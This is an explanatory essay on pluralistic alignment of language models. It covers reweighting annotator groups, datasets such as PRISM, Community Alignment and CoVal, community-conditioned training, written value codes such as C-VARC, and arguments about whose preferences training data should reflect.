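Suppose 1,000 people choose between telling the 26-year-old to move out and telling them to stay and save. Group A casts 80% of the votes and favors moving out by 70 to 30. Group B casts the other 20% and opposes it by 70 to 30. The pooled vote for moving out is

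0.8 · 70% + 0.2 · 30% = 62%

If A makes up only 30% of the population, each of its votes gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each of B's votes gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted vote is

0.3 · 70% + 0.7 · 30% = 42%

"Stay and save" is now the preferred answer, though nobody has changed their mind. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score for moving out minus the score for staying falls from 0.49 to −0.32.

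The correction makes the result less precise. Each of B's votes now counts more than nine times as much as one of A's, so 200 people largely decide the outcome. The 1,000 votes give about as much precision as 390 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights).

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of correction with simulated annotators, half of whom were more likely to call a tweet offensive. The researchers deleted half of that group's labels, then duplicated the remaining ones to restore the balance. A model trained on the rebalanced labels estimated what share of people would find a tweet offensive about as well as a model trained on the original labels. The correction hardly improved the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no classifications,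 probably because a modest change in the estimated share rarely moves it across 50%.

Weighting groups only helps if they judge differently. The simulated groups did so by design, but real demographic groups may not. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, sorted judges into clusters by the values that seemed to explain their earlier judgments. These clusters predicted judgments far better than demographic groupings of the same size.

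Reddit and Stack Exchange show vote totals but not who voted, so a developer can't calculate how much weight different people's preferences carry.

PRISM is one of the few preference datasets that record who the raters were. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used it to train models intended to better reflect the American public. The method borrows sortition from citizens' assemblies, which draw members by lottery while meeting quotas for traits such as age, education and religion. One model was trained on the preferences of a single panel of 145 people drawn this way, and another on those of all 1,394 available participants, each weighted by their chance of being drawn. GPT-5.2 compared the models' answers to 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on.

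Against a model trained on the unweighted data, the reweighted model won 52% of the time and the panel's model won 61.8% of the time. Representativeness alone can't easily explain the larger gain. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw, so we'd expect representativeness to improve both models about equally. The panel's model also made about ten times as many passes through its smaller dataset, though it kept its lead when the researchers trained it for fewer steps. They drew only one panel, so luck may have played a part. Although the panel matched American quotas, only 56 of its members took part from the United States.

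### Why weights can't fill gaps

A weight can only multiply votes that exist. If group B never voted, its share of the sample is zero, so its weight is undefined. Weighting also cannot add votes on questions that nobody asked or for answers that nobody offered.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how severe this limit can be. They took the prompts and original answers from PRISM and had an AI judge relabel every comparison in favor of a single value, such as tradition. This is like counting only the preferences of people who always choose the more traditional answer. After fine-tuning or preference optimization on these labels, the models expressed the chosen value better than their untrained versions only about half the time, close to chance. When the researchers used answers written to differ in values instead, the figure rose to 70–90%. The same AI judge labeled the data and scored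 the results in both conditions, so its errors are unlikely to explain the difference.

### Recruiting people to ask and judge

A developer who wants different questions and answers has to collect them. PRISM, Community Alignment and the data behind OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) all come from recruited participants, but they give those participants different amounts of control:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | OpenAI's data |
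|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | About 1,000 |
| Countries | 75, by birth | 5 | 19, by residence |
| Who asked | Participants | Participants and researchers | A model, working from scenarios about OpenAI's rules |
| Who answered | 21 models | One model, told to vary the values | Models simulating different viewpoints, plus GPT-4o |
| Language | Almost all English | 66% of comparisons not in English | English prompts |

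Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can see what changes when different people take part. The topics people asked about varied somewhat with their backgrounds. Older people asked more about elections and travel, women asked more about gender than men did, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. Only 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, though chance alone would produce about 1%. People of very different backgrounds asked about every topic.

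Changing the judges also changed which models ranked highest. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this is probably noise, since the rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. Each panel picked the model it rated highest, and the researchers checked how much other people liked it. In the American sample, all-male panels tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well. Panels of 100 white people seemed to do better than representative panels by the population's average rating, so a developer who looked only at that average would have preferred them, even though their choices left non-white people worse off.

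None of the models suited most people. Even the most popular one was Americans' first choice only 45% of the time when shown alongside three others. PRISM's participants were all English-speaking online workers, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They balanced a subset of 2,215 annotators by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt, which is rarely possible with PRISM.

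Recruiting a broad group of judges achieves little if all the answers are alike. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. Because most models lean the same way by default, they had one model write three answers to each opening question together so that the answers would differ in values. Annotators saw these three answers and an ordinary one from Llama. The range of values still depended on that first model, which sometimes introduced irrelevant ones, like the sustainability advice that annotators rejected.

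### Who decides what to do with public input?

OpenAI's participants ranked four answers to each prompt. The company then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

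That figure may overstate public support for the rules. As OpenAI points out, developers had already trained the ranking model on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the document. Participants never saw the Model Spec, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. The public could suggest changes, but OpenAI chose the prompts, and its internal reviewers adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

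The same participants also wrote and rated criteria for a good answer. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents these criteria in a full and a condensed version. The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including criteria that contradict each other. The condensed version keeps at most four per prompt, all compatible and highly rated.

Condensing the criteria removes some people's views. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one participant wants no moral or religious commentary, while another wants the Islamic context that explains why people accept the practice. The condensed version includes criteria for a neutral tone, evidence and a mention of gender equality, but none about Islam. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

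In a follow-up with 982 people, scores based on the criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, but predicted an individual participant's preferred answer only a little over 60% of the time.

### What reward models memorize about new judges

Even when developers recruit different judges, a reward model may learn the wrong thing from them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of PRISM, and did the same with part of Community Alignment. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. The researchers measured memorization as

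memorization = P(correct | pair in training) − P(correct | pair held out)

A high value means the reward model ranks a pair correctly after training on it but wouldn't have predicted the choice from other people's choices.

In PRISM, the strongest influence was which of the 21 models had written each answer. The reward models learned to recognize the style of popular models and memorized the cases where someone preferred an unpopular one. They also relied too heavily on an answer's length and whether it complied with the request.

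In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of these people came from a second round of recruitment, which Zhang and colleagues added to include more people with less education. These less-educated participants resembled the others in English proficiency and in the topics they discussed.

Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as an accident of how the data was collected. But less educated people may also have different preferences that the reward models failed to learn from so few examples. The two explanations are hard to separate because almost everyone in that group joined in the same round. Recruiting people of every education level in each round would let developers distinguish between the explanations. Testing the finished reward model on people whose data wasn't used in training, with separate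 results for each group, would also help, because an overall accuracy figure could hide a failure like this.

### Keeping communities apart

Pooling votes from different communities can cancel out preferences that conflict. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, avoid this by telling the model whose preference it is learning. An ordinary model learns P(answer | prompt), while theirs learns

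P(answer | prompt, community)

Developers can change whose preferences count by putting the subreddit's name in front of the prompt during supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The same comment can then win votes on r/Conservative and lose them on r/AskALiberal without the two results contradicting each other.

Kumar and colleagues built a dataset of about 1.4 million training pairs from 187 subreddits, using the same later-comment rule as Stanford's dataset. Unlike Stanford, they chose communities that discuss similar subjects but have different values or norms. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and asked GPT-4 which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit:

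| Theme | Right community beats no community | Wrong community beats right community |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Naming the right community helped in every theme, and naming the wrong one hurt most in politics. The effects are modest, partly because the question itself often reveals its community, so the name adds little.

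Human judges also preferred the answers tailored to a community, by 46.5% to 37.1%; the rest were ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, which suggests that the model trained without community names served conservatives poorly. But the judges were guessing what a community would upvote, and only 58% of them used the subreddit they judged at least occasionally.

This method needs no demographic records, so it suits forum data better than reweighting does. However, it treats each community as if everyone in it agreed. A conservative who disagrees with most of r/Conservative gets the majority's answer, with no influence from other communities. Kumar and colleagues warn that such models could reinforce stereotypes and echo chambers. Someone also has to choose the community when the model is in use. If the 26-year-old doesn't name one, the developer has to guess between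 a forum about personal finance and one for people who have cut off their parents, and that guess may determine the advice the user gets.

### Writing values down

Developers can also write down the values they want and train a model to follow them. Anyone can read and criticize such a text, which is difficult with a million votes. C-VARC, Wu and colleagues' collection of 257,609 Chinese rules of conduct, shows that many people and systems may contribute to such a text.

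The framework is the Chinese state's 12 "core socialist values", which include patriotism, civility and the rule of law. The researchers expanded these into 50 narrower values by consulting experts and earlier writing, including a text by Xi Jinping. A Qwen model then removed scenarios unrelated to the framework and turned the rest into rules.

Forty reviewers with backgrounds in AI or philosophy checked 36,000 of the rules. Their task was to delete rules unrelated to the framework and, where possible, rewrite those that conflicted with it. They found only 204 conflicts. Qwen had already filtered the material and written the rules, so this low number doesn't show that Zhihu's users share the official values. Where a user's view conflicted with the framework, the rewritten rule could be the opposite of what that user believed.

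Five other Chinese annotators then answered the test scenarios. They chose the option that fitted the Chinese rule 87.5 to 98.2% of the time overall, but their individual rates on politics ranged from 68 to 96%. Five people can't represent China, and the researchers don't intend C-VARC to represent everyone's values there.

The gain from training is also smaller than the comparison with abstract values suggests. Llama's score on a test of Chinese morality rose from 62.9% to 66.0% after training on examples built from the rules. Training on abstract values lowered the score to 53.1%, which accounts for most of the rules' 12.8-point advantage.

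Either a state or a company can write the rules. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as an evolving set of background values and explicit rules, and names public feedback as one way to improve it. In either case, the rules show which values the writers chose. To judge whether they chose fairly, outsiders also need to know whom the writers consulted and which objections they rejected.

### Should the data match the population?

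These remedies serve different aims. Developers might try to match a population's preferences, serve each user, or follow principles that don't depend on what most people prefer.

The best argument for matching judges to a population is democratic. A popular chatbot advises millions of people who had no say in its values, and a representative group of judges would give them some influence. Otherwise, that influence goes to whoever happened to use a forum or work for a labeling company.

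The main objection is that accurate data can reproduce a majority's prejudice. Suppose 60% of a country's adults think a 26-year-old son may leave home when he likes but an unmarried daughter needs her father's permission. A model trained on representative data would then learn to give women worse advice. A forum full of young graduates might produce a fairer label because its users don't represent the whole country.

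Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose training a model to reflect views in proportion to their support, instead of letting the majority win. They use pairwise choices to estimate how opinion might be divided. This protects minority views, but in the example above, the prejudiced answer would still appear about 60% of the time. The method may also conflict with ordinary training, since Sorensen found that current instruction tuning makes models worse at matching the spread of human answers.

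A model can match a whole population while misrepresenting every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two equally large groups. Option A is the choice of 80% of people in the first group and 20% in the second. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right, even though it has reversed the two groups.

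The case for serving each user starts with the fact that people within a population disagree. If even the most popular model is people's first choice less than half the time, any single standard will disappoint many of them. The 26-year-old also knows more about their own family than the people in a national sample do, and has to live with the decision.

But what a user wants may harm that user or someone else. Kirk and colleagues point out that people may like human-sounding chatbots despite evidence of harm. In one CoVal prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Helping the manager would harm applicants who have no part in the conversation. Under the crowd's condensed criteria for this prompt, the model should challenge the stereotype and warn about the law, so public input doesn't always favor prejudice.

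The strongest argument for principles is that some protections shouldn't depend on a vote or a user's wishes. A rule against sex discrimination should apply even where most people reject it. Principles can also guide a model on questions the training data doesn't cover.

The objection is that somebody has to choose and interpret the principles, and that person may be no wiser than the public. People could read a rule to respect families as requiring the daughter to obey her father or requiring the father to accept her choice. Similarly, OpenAI says that a rule in its own document, that models should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, could lead to quite different rankings depending on the reader's interpretation.

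The objection that majorities can be prejudiced is a good reason not to settle every question by vote, but a weaker reason not to collect representative data. Developers can use the data to find out whom a model serves badly without adopting the majority's view. Kirk and colleagues could detect the harm done by the all-white panels only because they had also recruited non-white participants and recorded their ratings separately.
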